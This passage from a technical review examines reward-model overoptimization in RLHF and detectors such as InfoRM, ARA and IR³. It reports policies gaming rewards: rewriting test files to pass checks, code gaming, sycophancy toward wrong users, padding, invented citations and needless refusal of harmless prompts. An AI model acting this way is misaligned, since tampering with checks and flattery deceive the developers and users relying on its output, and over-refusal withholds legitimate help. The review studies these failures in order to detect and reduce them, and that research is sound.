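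Human comparisons avoid this because the SFT model usually writes both answers in a pair. In those pairs, the reward model can't predict the winner from which model wrote it, so it has to rely on other differences in the text.

Mutual-Taught reverses the two roles by labeling the newer policy's answer as preferred. If the SFT model were the older policy in this example, the optimal scores on unfiltered pairs would be 1.10 for both the well-explained answer and the invented study, and −1.95 for the short answer. Training on these scores pushes the policy further in the direction it has just moved.

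VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), trains a policy on a checker's verdict of 0 or 1 multiplied by a discriminator's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. On a bug-fixing task, VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65% and kept the edits as small as a human programmer's. With the discriminator as the only reward, the edits were also small, but accuracy did not improve.

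The discriminator did help against an exploit in an arithmetic task. The policy returned both a solution and the test file that checked it, so it could earn the reward by rewriting the tests. Without the discriminator, more than 96% of the policy's answers did this, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, exploitation rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%. The log-ratio explains the fall well. Tampering appeared in only 10% of the demonstrations, so the score for tampering fell once the policy did it more often than that.

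### Why adversarial pairs must be few and filtered

Suppose people compared 1,000 pairs of honest answers, one short and one well explained, and chose the well-explained one 750 times. Based on these comparisons alone, the well-explained answer scores log 3, or about 1.10, above the short one.

The developer then adds unfiltered pairs that label an SFT answer as preferred and a policy sample as rejected. In 42% of these pairs (0.7 × 0.6) a short answer beats a well-explained one, and in 2% (0.2 × 0.1) the reverse happens. After 1,250 added pairs, each type has won 775 comparisons against the other, cancelling out the human preference. Further pairs reverse it, and the gap approaches 3.04 points in favour of the short answer.

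A filter changes this if it lets only answers that cite invented studies become rejected answers. The two honest types then appear in the added pairs only as preferred answers, so the pairs raise both types' scores above those of answers that cite invented studies. The human comparisons still determine which honest type scores higher. This is consistent with the limit of about 1,000 filtered pairs that Bukharin and colleagues found for Adv-RM, although they suspect a different cause.

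### Adversarial Preference Optimization

The method in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, APO for short, lies between imitation learning and reward modeling. Its preferred answers come from GPT-4 instead of the SFT model, and its rejected answers come from the policy. The loss also keeps the human pairs:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{BT}}(\text{GPT-4 answers over policy samples}) + \beta_2\, L_{\mathrm{BT}}(\text{human pairs})$$

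The team had to make *β*₂ fairly large, because the reward model otherwise overfitted to the smaller set of GPT-4 pairs.

APO needs a good answer to every prompt it uses for these pairs, although the paper says that the reward model adapts "without any additional annotation". The team collected GPT-4 answers to about 20,000 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data as a stand-in for human-written answers, which the team acknowledges cost far more than comparisons. About 5,000 requests failed because the dialogues broke OpenAI's content rules, so the team filled the gaps with prewritten refusals and the better answers from the original data.

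The reward models had 7 billion parameters. The table gives their accuracy on about 4,700 human test pairs and their calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| Human pairs only, trained further | 63.5% | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 pairs only | 56.6% | 0.167 |
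| APO, round 1 | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| APO, round 2 | 67.1% | 0.025 |
| APO, round 3 | 67.6% | 0.031 |

A reward model trained on all 86,000 human pairs reached 72.3%, so APO closed about half the gap with less than a quarter of the human labels. But 3.7 of the 4.5 points came in the first round, when the rejected answers were samples from the SFT model. The policy hadn't changed yet, so this gain can't come from adapting to its changes. It probably reflects information from GPT-4 about what a good answer looks like. The two later rounds followed the policy and added 0.8 points, about one standard error. The test pairs also weren't policy samples, so the experiment doesn't measure how much gold agreement was lost because the policy moved.

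APO also improved the policies. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with DPO on the baseline reward model's labels beat its SFT model in 68.9% of comparisons and lost 14.9%. With APO's labels, it won 74.2% and again lost 14.9%. The team didn't test APO with PPO because they found PPO too slow.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) took the same idea further by dropping the human pairs. Chi, Wu and colleagues trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator that learned to score GPT-5's answers above the student's. The lack of preference information does no harm here because the goal is to resemble the teacher. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 on the paper's main test, close to the teacher's 51.7.

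They also compared a frozen discriminator with one that kept training. With the frozen one, the student began exploiting the reward after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With the updated one, they saw no exploitation over thousands of steps. But they chose each run's final version partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, so the reported scores come from versions without the most obvious exploit.

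### GAN problems that carry over

Keeping human comparisons in the loss removes some difficulties of GANs and imitation learning. When the policy matches *p*, the log-ratio is flat, but the reward model can still learn a ranking from the human comparisons. APO's accuracy was 67.6% with these comparisons and 56.6% without them, which supports this. Human comparisons should also let a policy improve beyond the model that wrote the preferred answers, since the preferred answer can be one that is rare under *p*. This is an inference from the loss, and the APO experiments didn't compare any policy with GPT-4.

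When a GAN's generator is still poor, the discriminator rejects its samples with near certainty, and the generator gets almost no gradient from log(1 − *D*). Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to maximize log *D* instead. The distillation experiments had a related problem. Chi and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers, and skipping this step lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.7. They attribute the drop to the discriminator telling the two models apart too easily at the start.

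In RLHF the timing is different if the preferred answers come from the SFT model. The policy starts as a copy of that model, so a discriminator can't tell their answers apart at first, but this gets easier as training goes on. At a KL divergence of 100, as in Ono and colleagues' experiment, the discriminator would give the policy's answers an average score of −100, while human comparisons usually support gaps of a few points. This extends the GAN problem by analogy, and the cited experiments don't test it.

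A generator that trains too long against the same discriminator can collapse onto a few outputs, which Goodfellow and colleagues call the "Helvetica scenario". Policies collapse in a similar way without a discriminator. When Damani and colleagues trained a policy to write stories that an AI judge would prefer to human ones, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Adding an updated discriminator brought the mix of stories closer to the human one, because the discriminator can use any feature that appears too often to recognize the policy's stories. This works only if the preferred answers are themselves varied.

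**Cycling.** The two networks can chase each other without settling. In the example of three answer types, suppose the KL penalty refers to the SFT model, as in ordinary RLHF, and β is still 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to *p*²/*q*, which overshoots the SFT model:

| Answer | Policy before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, one sentence | 10% | 98% | 10% |
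| Honest, well explained | 60% | 1.3% | 60% |
| Cites an invented study | 30% | 0.7% | 30% |

After round 1, the invented study is rarer than in the SFT model, so the retrained reward model gives it a bonus and the exploit returns. With β below 1, these swings would grow. Small policy updates should dampen them, but they can still occur in practice. When Damani and colleagues let their discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Giving the discriminator short summaries instead made training steadier.

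APO suggests that human pairs alone don't guarantee stability. One variant kept training the same reward model from round to round instead of restarting it. Its policy was the best of all in the second round, but training failed in the third, when the reward model's calibration error had reached 0.093.

Ma and colleagues attribute part of the instability to forgetting. If the student policy switches from inventing facts to refusing to answer, a discriminator trained only on the latest samples no longer trains on invented facts and may stop penalizing them. They filled half of each training batch with comparisons from earlier versions of the student, without increasing the batch size. The discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers then fell below chance once during training instead of six times, and the students' results improved by 1 to 2 points.

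## Signals that flag an exploit without a human label

A discriminator lowers the reward of every kind of answer that has become more common during training, good or bad. A detector is meant to be more selective. It computes a signal for each policy sample, and if the signal is strong, the developer lowers the sample's reward or retrains the reward model on it as a bad example. In Adv-RM, the signal was the gap between two reward models' scores, which correlated with quality on adversarial answers but hardly at all on ordinary ones. Three newer methods compute their signal from the internals of a single reward model.

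The October 2025 version of InfoRM penalizes answers whose internal representations are far from those of the SFT model's answers. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA, February 2026) trains a classifier on the output of a policy that searches for flaws. IR³ (February 2026) reconstructs the reward that a finished policy seems to have followed, then removes the parts that produce exploits. Policies improved in all three sets of experiments, but ARA also uses task-specific checks, and IR³ needs labelled examples of exploits. Little is known yet about how often the detectors flag good answers of a kind that the SFT model never wrote.

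### InfoRM's compressed representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply the information bottleneck to the human preference pairs, whereas RLP-UML applied it to policy samples. Their reward model squeezes each answer into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. As in RLP-UML, it draws each number from a normal distribution that depends on the answer. A small network then turns the numbers into the score. The loss is

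$$L = L_{\mathrm{BT}} + \kappa \sum_{y \in \{y^+,\, y^-\}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(s \mid x, y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where *s* is the compressed representation and *κ* was 0.1 in the best setting. The KL term charges for every coordinate that departs from a standard normal distribution. A coordinate with centre 0 and spread 1 costs nothing but carries no information about the answer. An answer that moves the centre to 2 adds 0.2 to the loss. The network therefore keeps a feature only if the feature improves its predictions of human choices by more than it costs.

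The bottleneck removes features that don't help predict the human labels. If people tended to choose longer answers, length does help, so the bottleneck isn't trained to drop it entirely. Even so, policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained against a standard reward model. InfoRM also raised accuracy on RewardBench by 1 to 4 points for the four base models, with little change on most held-out pairs from the training datasets.

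### Distance from the SFT model's answers

Miao and colleagues compute the average *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ* of the SFT answers' representations. The signal for a new answer is its Mahalanobis distance from that average:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (s-\mu)}$$

This distance measures each direction in units of its normal variation. If SFT answers vary by 1 along one coordinate and, independently, by 0.1 along another, a shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 along the first and 5 along the second. Ordinary Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which ignore these differences in variation, didn't separate exploits from other answers.

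The threshold comes from a significance test that flags an answer if fewer than 1% of SFT answers would lie that far out. If the SFT representations follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate. With 128 coordinates, SFT answers have an average squared distance of 128, and the cutoff is about 168. The cutoff distance is therefore 13.0, only about 15% above the typical 11.3.

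The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of policy samples that the test flags, and developers can track it during training. The 1% rate depends on a normal distribution, which the team approximates by dropping the most extreme SFT answers before the test. Those answers would count as outliers, so the true rate on SFT answers is probably higher than 1%.

To check whether outliers are exploits, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label policy answers from four models on 15 datasets, looking for severe repetition, needless refusal and drifting off topic. The answers GPT-4 marked were much further from the SFT answers than the rest, which stayed close to them. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers didn't reliably correspond to exploits.

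Citing an invented study fits none of GPT-4's three criteria, so the GPT-4 check can't show whether InfoRM would detect it. InfoRM also tests answers one at a time, so a habit that the SFT model already had can spread through the policy's answers without producing any outliers. For example, lists became far more common during policy training in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, yet a single list may look ordinary.

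### The distance penalty

InfoRM doesn't retrain the reward model on the answers it flags. During reinforcement learning it subtracts the distance from every answer's score, with no threshold. This penalty, called IBL, gives the objective

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \gamma\, D(s)\big]$$

with *γ* = 0.1 in the recommended setting. An answer at distance 11 loses 1.1 points and one at distance 30 loses 3.0.

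Miao and colleagues also justify the penalty mathematically. Assume the score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, *θ*·*s*, and that the true weights lie within an ellipsoid of size √*B* around the fitted weights. The lowest score consistent with this uncertainty is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \theta^{\top} s = \hat\theta^{\top} s - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{s^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, s}$$

which is the fitted score minus a multiple of the distance from zero. Replacing zero with the SFT average gives IBL. The argument covers errors in the weights. It doesn't cover a representation that lacks the information needed to tell a real study from an invented one, because both answers would then sit at the same distance.

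The team trained policies with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and had GPT-4 compare their answers. The table gives the win and loss percentages for the Llama 2 7B policy trained with InfoRM and IBL. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8–10.9 | 65.8–6.4 | 56.0–11.5 | 67.4–6.3 |
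| Standard reward model, KL penalty | 66.3–9.6 | 42.8–16.1 | 45.5–17.4 | 47.3–12.6 |
| InfoRM | 28.2–24.2 | 39.2–16.3 | 28.6–27.6 | 41.3–18.1 |
| InfoRM, KL penalty | 57.0–13.0 | 30.0–24.2 | 40.6–18.6 | 31.5–27.3 |

IBL adds little to InfoRM on the general prompts (the first and third columns) but much more on the safety prompts. With Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, InfoRM without a penalty, which relies on compression alone, lost slightly more often than it won on harmlessness against a standard reward model with a KL penalty.

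Win rates judged by GPT-4 over the course of training are the best evidence that the method delays overoptimization. The policy trained against a standard reward model got worse late in training. InfoRM prevented this on helpfulness prompts but not fully on harmlessness prompts, where IBL stabilized the policy. The team also cites the low MOP of policies trained with IBL, but IBL penalizes the same distance that MOP is based on, so MOP would fall whether or not the answers improved. A fairer test used MOP to decide when to stop PPO early against a standard reward model, and the resulting policy beat one trained with a KL penalty.

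### A classifier trained against a second policy

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two networks against each other while the reward model stays frozen. One is a policy, the Hacker, which starts from the SFT model and searches for answers that score high. The other is the Auditor, a classifier with 25 to 50 million parameters. It reads the numbers that the reward model computes just before the score and returns *A*, the estimated probability that the answer is genuinely good. The Hacker maximizes

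$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) + 0.5 \log A(x,y)\big] - 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_H \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

An answer that the Auditor rates at 0.9 loses 0.05 points, and one it rates at 0.1 loses 1.15. The Hacker therefore has to find exploits that the Auditor doesn't yet recognize, and the Auditor then trains on them.

The Auditor trains once for every five Hacker updates during a warm-up. Afterwards it trains only when its average rating of recent Hacker answers exceeds 0.5, which means the Hacker is evading detection. A store of 1,000 older answers keeps the Auditor from forgetting earlier exploits, much like the older samples that Ma and colleagues mixed into their batches.

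### Where the Auditor's labels come from

The Auditor's good examples are the answers people preferred in the original data. The team checks them against a task-specific measure of the truth, so the method uses outside information beyond the preference pairs. For the bad examples, it takes the Hacker's answers and filters them with a formula. Let *h⁺*, *h⁻* and *h_H* be the reward model's representations of the preferred, rejected and Hacker answers to one prompt, and *r⁺*, *r⁻* and *r_H* their scores. Then

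$$C = \cos\big(h^+ - h^-,\; h_H - h^-\big), \qquad G = \max\left(0,\, \frac{r_H - r^+}{|r^+ - r^-|}\right), \qquad S = (1 - C)\,G$$

*G* measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one. *C* is close to 1 if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same way that the preferred answer does. If the rejected answer scores 1.0, the preferred one 2.0 and the Hacker's 3.5, then *G* is 1.5. If *C* is 0.9, *S* is 0.15, and the Hacker's answer seems to have more of what people liked. If *C* is 0.2, *S* is 1.2, and the answer becomes a bad example.

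An excellent answer that is good in a way the human pair didn't illustrate would also have a high *G* and a low *C*, so the formula would label it an exploit.

An ablation suggests that the direction *C* matters less than whether the Hacker wrote the answer. The team measured detection by AUC, the probability that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit (0.5 is chance). The full formula averaged 0.82, *G* alone gave 0.78, and labelling every Hacker answer as an exploit gave 0.74. Most of the Auditor's skill therefore seems to come from telling the Hacker's answers from the human-preferred ones, as a discriminator does. Confirming the exploits with the true task measure gave 0.80, so cleaner labels would not have helped much.

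### Lowering the reward

After this contest, the Auditor is frozen and a new policy trains on a reduced reward:

$$r_{\mathrm{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\, A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

The best *γ* was 2 for two of the tasks and 3 for code. Among high-scoring answers, the Auditor's average rating was 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. At *γ* = 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%.

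Multiplying a flagged answer's score by a small factor lowers it only if the score is positive. A score of −2 would rise to about −0.1, which rewards the exploit. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer has to shift them first to make them positive. The scores in the paper appear to run from 0 to 1, which avoids the problem.

The team tested three kinds of exploit: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), padding, and code gaming (writing code that passes the tests without solving the task). The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. For the "Retrained reward model" row, the team added the Hacker's answers to the reward model's training data instead of using the Auditor. The InfoRM row uses the 2024 version, without IBL.

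| Training | Sycophancy, % | Helpfulness | Length, tokens | Code gaming, % | Code solved, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| InfoRM | 43.7 | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| ARA | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

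ARA cut all three exploits the most and kept nearly all the helpfulness that PPO had gained. However, code gaming was still almost five times as common as in the SFT model.

The reward model retrained on the exploits with ordinary preference training does worse than the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues attribute the gap to retraining being a one-time fix while the Auditor acts continuously, but the Auditor doesn't learn during policy training either. The strength of the intervention may explain more of the gap. The Auditor removes about 95% of an exploit's reward, while retraining on preference pairs only has to push the exploit's score below that of the other response in the pair.

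### Transfer between code and conversation

Exploits spread from one task to another. A Llama 2 policy trained as a Hacker only on code gaming gave sycophantic answers to 58.7% of test questions, up from 36.2% for the SFT model. (This increase is described in the paper's introduction as 22.5%, but it is 22.5 percentage points.) Training the Hacker on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

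Detection transferred much less. An Auditor that had trained on sycophancy recognized padding with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, and the reverse was similar. Whenever training or testing involved code gaming and the other side didn't, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.62, not far above chance. The effect on policies followed the same pattern:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy, % | Length, tokens | Code gaming, % |
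|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor (PPO) | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
| Sycophancy | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Padding | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| Code gaming | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |

Auditors also reduced exploits on tasks they were not trained on, and even a weak classifier helped. But with an Auditor that had never seen code gaming, about half of the policy's code was still exploits. Exploits transferred between tasks more easily than the ability to detect them, so a developer who trains an Auditor only on known tasks could still miss exploits on a new one.

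### Reconstructing the reward a policy has followed

Largely the same group, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a finished policy and don't need access to its reward model. They recover a reward by contrastive inverse reinforcement learning. For each prompt, a new network sees one answer from the trained policy *π_E* and four from the SFT model, and learns to pick out the trained policy's answer by giving it the highest score. The best scores are again a log-ratio:

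$$\hat r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

If the policy is optimal under its KL penalty, the log-ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's equals the original reward divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt. This log-ratio is a poor measure of quality, but here it is used only to find out what the policy was trained to optimize, including any flaws in that reward.

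To test the reconstruction, the team trained Llama 2 7B policies against five known reward models and compared the recovered rewards with the originals. The rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. The paper's introduction claims a correlation of at least 0.89 for all five, but only the best one reached that. GPT-4 preferred policies trained from scratch on the recovered reward in 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original policies, which is close to a tie. In one comparison, DPO on the same answers reproduced the policy slightly better, but it doesn't produce a separate reward that researchers can analyze.

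### Which features count as exploits

The next step splits the recovered reward into parts by running a sparse autoencoder on the layer just before the score. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The score is a weighted sum of that layer's numbers, so it splits into one contribution per feature. For example, an answer's score of 3.0 might consist of 1.4 for relevance, 0.6 for specific detail and 1.0 for citing studies.

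This list does not separate good features from exploits, so the team uses about 100 to 500 labelled examples of exploits for each type of problem to tell them apart. For each feature, the team computes the average contribution on these examples, subtracts the average on ordinary data, and divides by the feature's standard deviation. It flags a feature if the result exceeds 2 and the feature raises the reward. An average over 100 answers varies only a tenth as much as a single answer, so few features would pass this threshold by chance. A feature can still pass for the wrong reason. For example, features for medical vocabulary could pass if the labelled exploits were mostly medical answers.

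Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the examples require some prior knowledge of the exploit. The method found features for padding, which GPT-4o described in terms such as needless caveats and restatement, and for excessive caution, such as standard refusal phrases. Summing the flagged features' contributions gave a detector with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward. The abstract's claim of more than 90% precision has no matching figure in the results tables.

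The team repaired the policies by training them further with the flagged contributions either left out of the reward or subtracted from it. A version that takes less compute skips reinforcement learning. It samples 16 answers to each prompt and trains the policy to imitate the one with the highest corrected reward. In the table, the first two columns come from a gold-reward experiment on overoptimization and the last two from an experiment on excessive caution.

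| Method | Gold score | Excess of proxy over gold | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| IR³, flagged features left out | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| IR³, flagged features subtracted | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| IR³, imitation of best answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

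Subtracting the flagged features did best, but it can also penalize good answers. Suppose one answer invents a study and scores 2.0, while another accurately cites a real study and scores 2.6. The citation feature contributes 1.0 to each score. An honest answer without citations scores 2.2, with nothing from the flagged feature. After subtraction, the three answers score 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2, so the well-sourced answer drops from first place to second.

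### False alarms on good new answers

Reinforcement learning is supposed to produce answers that the SFT model rarely wrote, so good new answers are unusual too, not just exploits. A detector's false alarms matter more when exploits are rare. For sycophancy, Beigi and colleagues report that their detector, the Auditor, wrongly flags 6.8% of genuine answers and misses 8.6% of exploits. (They don't define which class counts as positive, so the two rates may be swapped, but that would barely change the example below.) Suppose 20 of 1,000 policy samples early in training are exploits. The Auditor catches 18 of them but also flags 67 of the 980 good answers, so almost four in five flags are false alarms. If the policy has gone wrong and 400 of the 1,000 answers are exploits, it catches 366 and flags 41 good answers, so nine in ten flags are correct.

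The average rate can also hide which good answers are falsely flagged. In the next example, 100 of the good answers are of a kind the SFT model never wrote. The rates for the good answers are invented.

| Type of answer | Number | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 20 | 91% | 18 |
| Good, familiar kind | 880 | 2% | 18 |
| Good, new kind | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The overall false-alarm rate is still 6.9%, but the detector flags half of the new good answers. Suppose that a flagged answer keeps 6% of its reward and an unflagged one 80%, roughly as in ARA at *γ* = 2. If new good answers score 4 and familiar ones 3, their average rewards fall to 1.7 and 2.4, so the policy would learn to go back to the familiar kind. Retraining the reward model on the flagged answers as bad examples would be riskier still, since 68 of the 86 labels would be wrong.

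The reported error rates may also be too low. If 93.2% of genuine answers lie above the Auditor's threshold and 91.4% of exploits lie below it, the AUC must be at least 0.85, but the paper reports 0.82 for sycophancy. The error rates and the AUC must therefore come from different sets of answers, with the error rates measured on the easier set. If the Auditor's ratings of genuine answers and of exploits were normally distributed with equal spread and an AUC of 0.82, catching 91.4% of exploits would mean flagging about 53% of genuine answers.

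ARA comes closest to testing false alarms on unusual answers. The 500 genuine answers in its main detection test came from the preference data, as did the Auditor's good examples. A harder test used genuine answers that differed from the rejected ones in an unusual direction, and exploits that differed in the usual one. The average AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, which is encouraging, but the team gives no false-alarm rate for this set. The policies also scored only 0.6 points below PPO's on helpfulness, which suggests that false alarms did little damage at *γ* = 2. Above the best *γ*, the reduction began to suppress good behaviour.

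Miao and colleagues' plots show that policy answers without the three faults GPT-4 checked for mostly stayed near the SFT answers. This is evidence against frequent false alarms, though GPT-4 didn't separate improved answers from those that were only free of faults. IR³'s caution experiment tests refusal, which is an exploit on a harmless prompt but correct on a harmful one. After the team subtracted the refusal features, the policy still refused 91.2% of harmful prompts. A direct test would take the policy samples that a gold reward rates above every SFT answer and count how many the detector flags. None of the three papers includes that count in its main results.

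## Reward errors that unlabeled samples cannot correct

InfoRM, ARA and IR³ all have to distinguish exploits from improvements, but an answer can be unusual in either case. The same problem affects every method that updates a reward model without new labels.

A reward model can score an answer wrongly because its training data included no similar answers, so the score is an extrapolation. It can also learn a wrong preference from the human comparisons, for example because annotators favored long, confident or agreeable answers. A label-free method can reduce extrapolation errors if its assumption about the new answers is correct. It usually preserves errors in the human labels, because it uses those labels as ground truth.

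Gold-reward experiments can't show the second kind of error, because the gold model's labels are right by definition.

### Two gold rewards behind the same data

Suppose people have compared only honest answers to the question about vitamin C and colds. The policy then starts citing a study that nobody has checked. The gold reward is A if the study is real and B if the policy fabricated it, where A and B are made-up scores.

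| Answer | Did people compare it? | Gold reward A | Gold reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, one sentence | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, well explained | Yes | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cites an unchecked study | No | 2.0 | −1.0 |

Under either gold reward, people prefer the well-explained answer to the short one 75% of the time. The labels are therefore equally probable under A and B. The policy samples don't help, because the policy trained on a reward model that learned from those labels, and the gold reward had no other influence on it. With *D* for the labeled data and *S* for the policy samples,

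$$\frac{P(D, S \mid A)}{P(D, S \mid B)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = 1$$

A million more samples would leave this ratio at 1. Raising the third answer's score means assuming A, and lowering it means assuming B. A policy that cites the study in 80% of its answers and writes the well-explained answer otherwise has an average gold score of 1.82 under A and −0.58 under B. A policy that never cites the study scores 1.1 under both.

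Errors in the labels can go unnoticed in the same way. If people choose the well-explained answer 75% of the time, it may be 1.1 points better, or it may be only 0.3 points better, with annotators adding 0.8 points for its length. Both explanations predict the same choices, so more comparisons from the same annotators wouldn't show which is correct.

More generally, several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are infinite (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example of two reward functions that produce the same preferences between short stretches of behavior but have different best actions.

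The ambiguity doesn't always matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a developer who only wants the best policy can use any reward function that has the same best policies as the true one. A and B don't meet this condition because they favor different policies.

### Opposite labels for the same answer

Label-free methods make assumptions that can contradict each other. Mutual-Taught marks the newer policy's answer as preferred, while Adv-RM marks an answer as rejected if one reward model scores it high and another scores it very low. The same answer could pass both methods' filters and be labeled preferred by one and rejected by the other.

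Mutual-Taught's label is right if the latest round of training improved this kind of answer. Adv-RM's label is right if the second reward model's low score reflects a real flaw in the answer, but wrong if that model gives low scores to anything unfamiliar. This is a risk when the second model was trained on the same human-labeled pairs as the first.

Both conditions can hold in the same training run, for different answers. Early in training, most new kinds of answer may be improvements, while later most may be exploits. The reward model's score rises in both periods, so a developer can't tell from the samples when the change happens.

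Reweighting avoids guessing new labels, and Ackermann and colleagues show that it approaches the best fit for the current policy as the number of labels grows. But the fit is to the annotators' choices, so any bias in those choices remains.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Making the reward model very accurate before training the policy may not avoid the problem. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) found that a bound on a reward model's expected error can't in general guarantee low regret, which is the gap in true reward between the best policy and the one that training produces.

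Suppose the SFT model writes a particular bad answer once in a million samples. The reward model gives that answer 2 points, though it deserves −1, and correctly scores every other answer 0. The average error over the SFT model's answers is only 0.000003 points. Under the KL-penalized objective with β = 0.1, however, the optimal policy multiplies the bad answer's probability relative to the other answers by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so it writes the bad answer 99.8% of the time. At β = 1 the factor is only 7.4, and the bad answer appears about 7 times in a million.

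In this example, the harm depends on how rare the bad answer is and how weak the KL penalty is. If the average error is at most *ε*, the reward model can overrate an answer of probability *p* by at most *ε/p*. A small average error therefore rules out badly overrated harmful answers only if it is small compared with the probability of each one. For an answer that appears once in a million samples, guaranteeing that it is overrated by less than half a point would require an average error below 0.0000005, which few test sets are large enough to check.

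*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy it produces. Ordinary prediction error doesn't match the purpose of a reward model, because the policy depends exponentially on the model's score.

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a similar limit for attempts to remove a known bias. It constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, and varies only the starting policy. The correction succeeds in one case and succeeds with side effects in another. In the other two, it shifts the policy toward a different bias or overcorrects. Every score computed on the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward of each test answer.

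The paper also proves that a tester can distinguish these outcomes by measuring the true reward, along with other suspect features, on answers from the policies trained before and after the correction. That requires judgements of policy samples, which a label-free method doesn't have. None of the 30 published corrections the paper surveyed came with all the evidence needed to show success.

### Errors that many reward models share

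Comparing reward models can reveal some extrapolation errors. In ensemble experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, two reward models with different pretraining picked different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time, although all the models were about equally accurate on familiar data.

The comparison fails when the models make the same error. Copying from the source text persisted despite the ensemble, as did lists and long summaries. The longest sequence shared by a summary and its source doubled in length during policy training, although summaries that people preferred contained only slightly more copied text than those they rejected.

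A judge can share the reward model's errors too. Eisenstein and colleagues found less reward exploitation when the judge was another reward model trained on the same human preferences than when it was PaLM 2, a language model that had not trained on those preferences. Evaluation by a model with the same training data can therefore make a policy look better than it is.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models for several biases. In one test, the user suggests an answer to a question that the reward model gets right without the suggestion. The table shows how often each model then favored the user's answer.

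| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer had the hedge, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

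These reward models aren't independent, since the three Skywork models share a training pipeline. The averages also don't show whether the models fail on the same questions. If they fail on different ones, an ensemble could still catch some errors.

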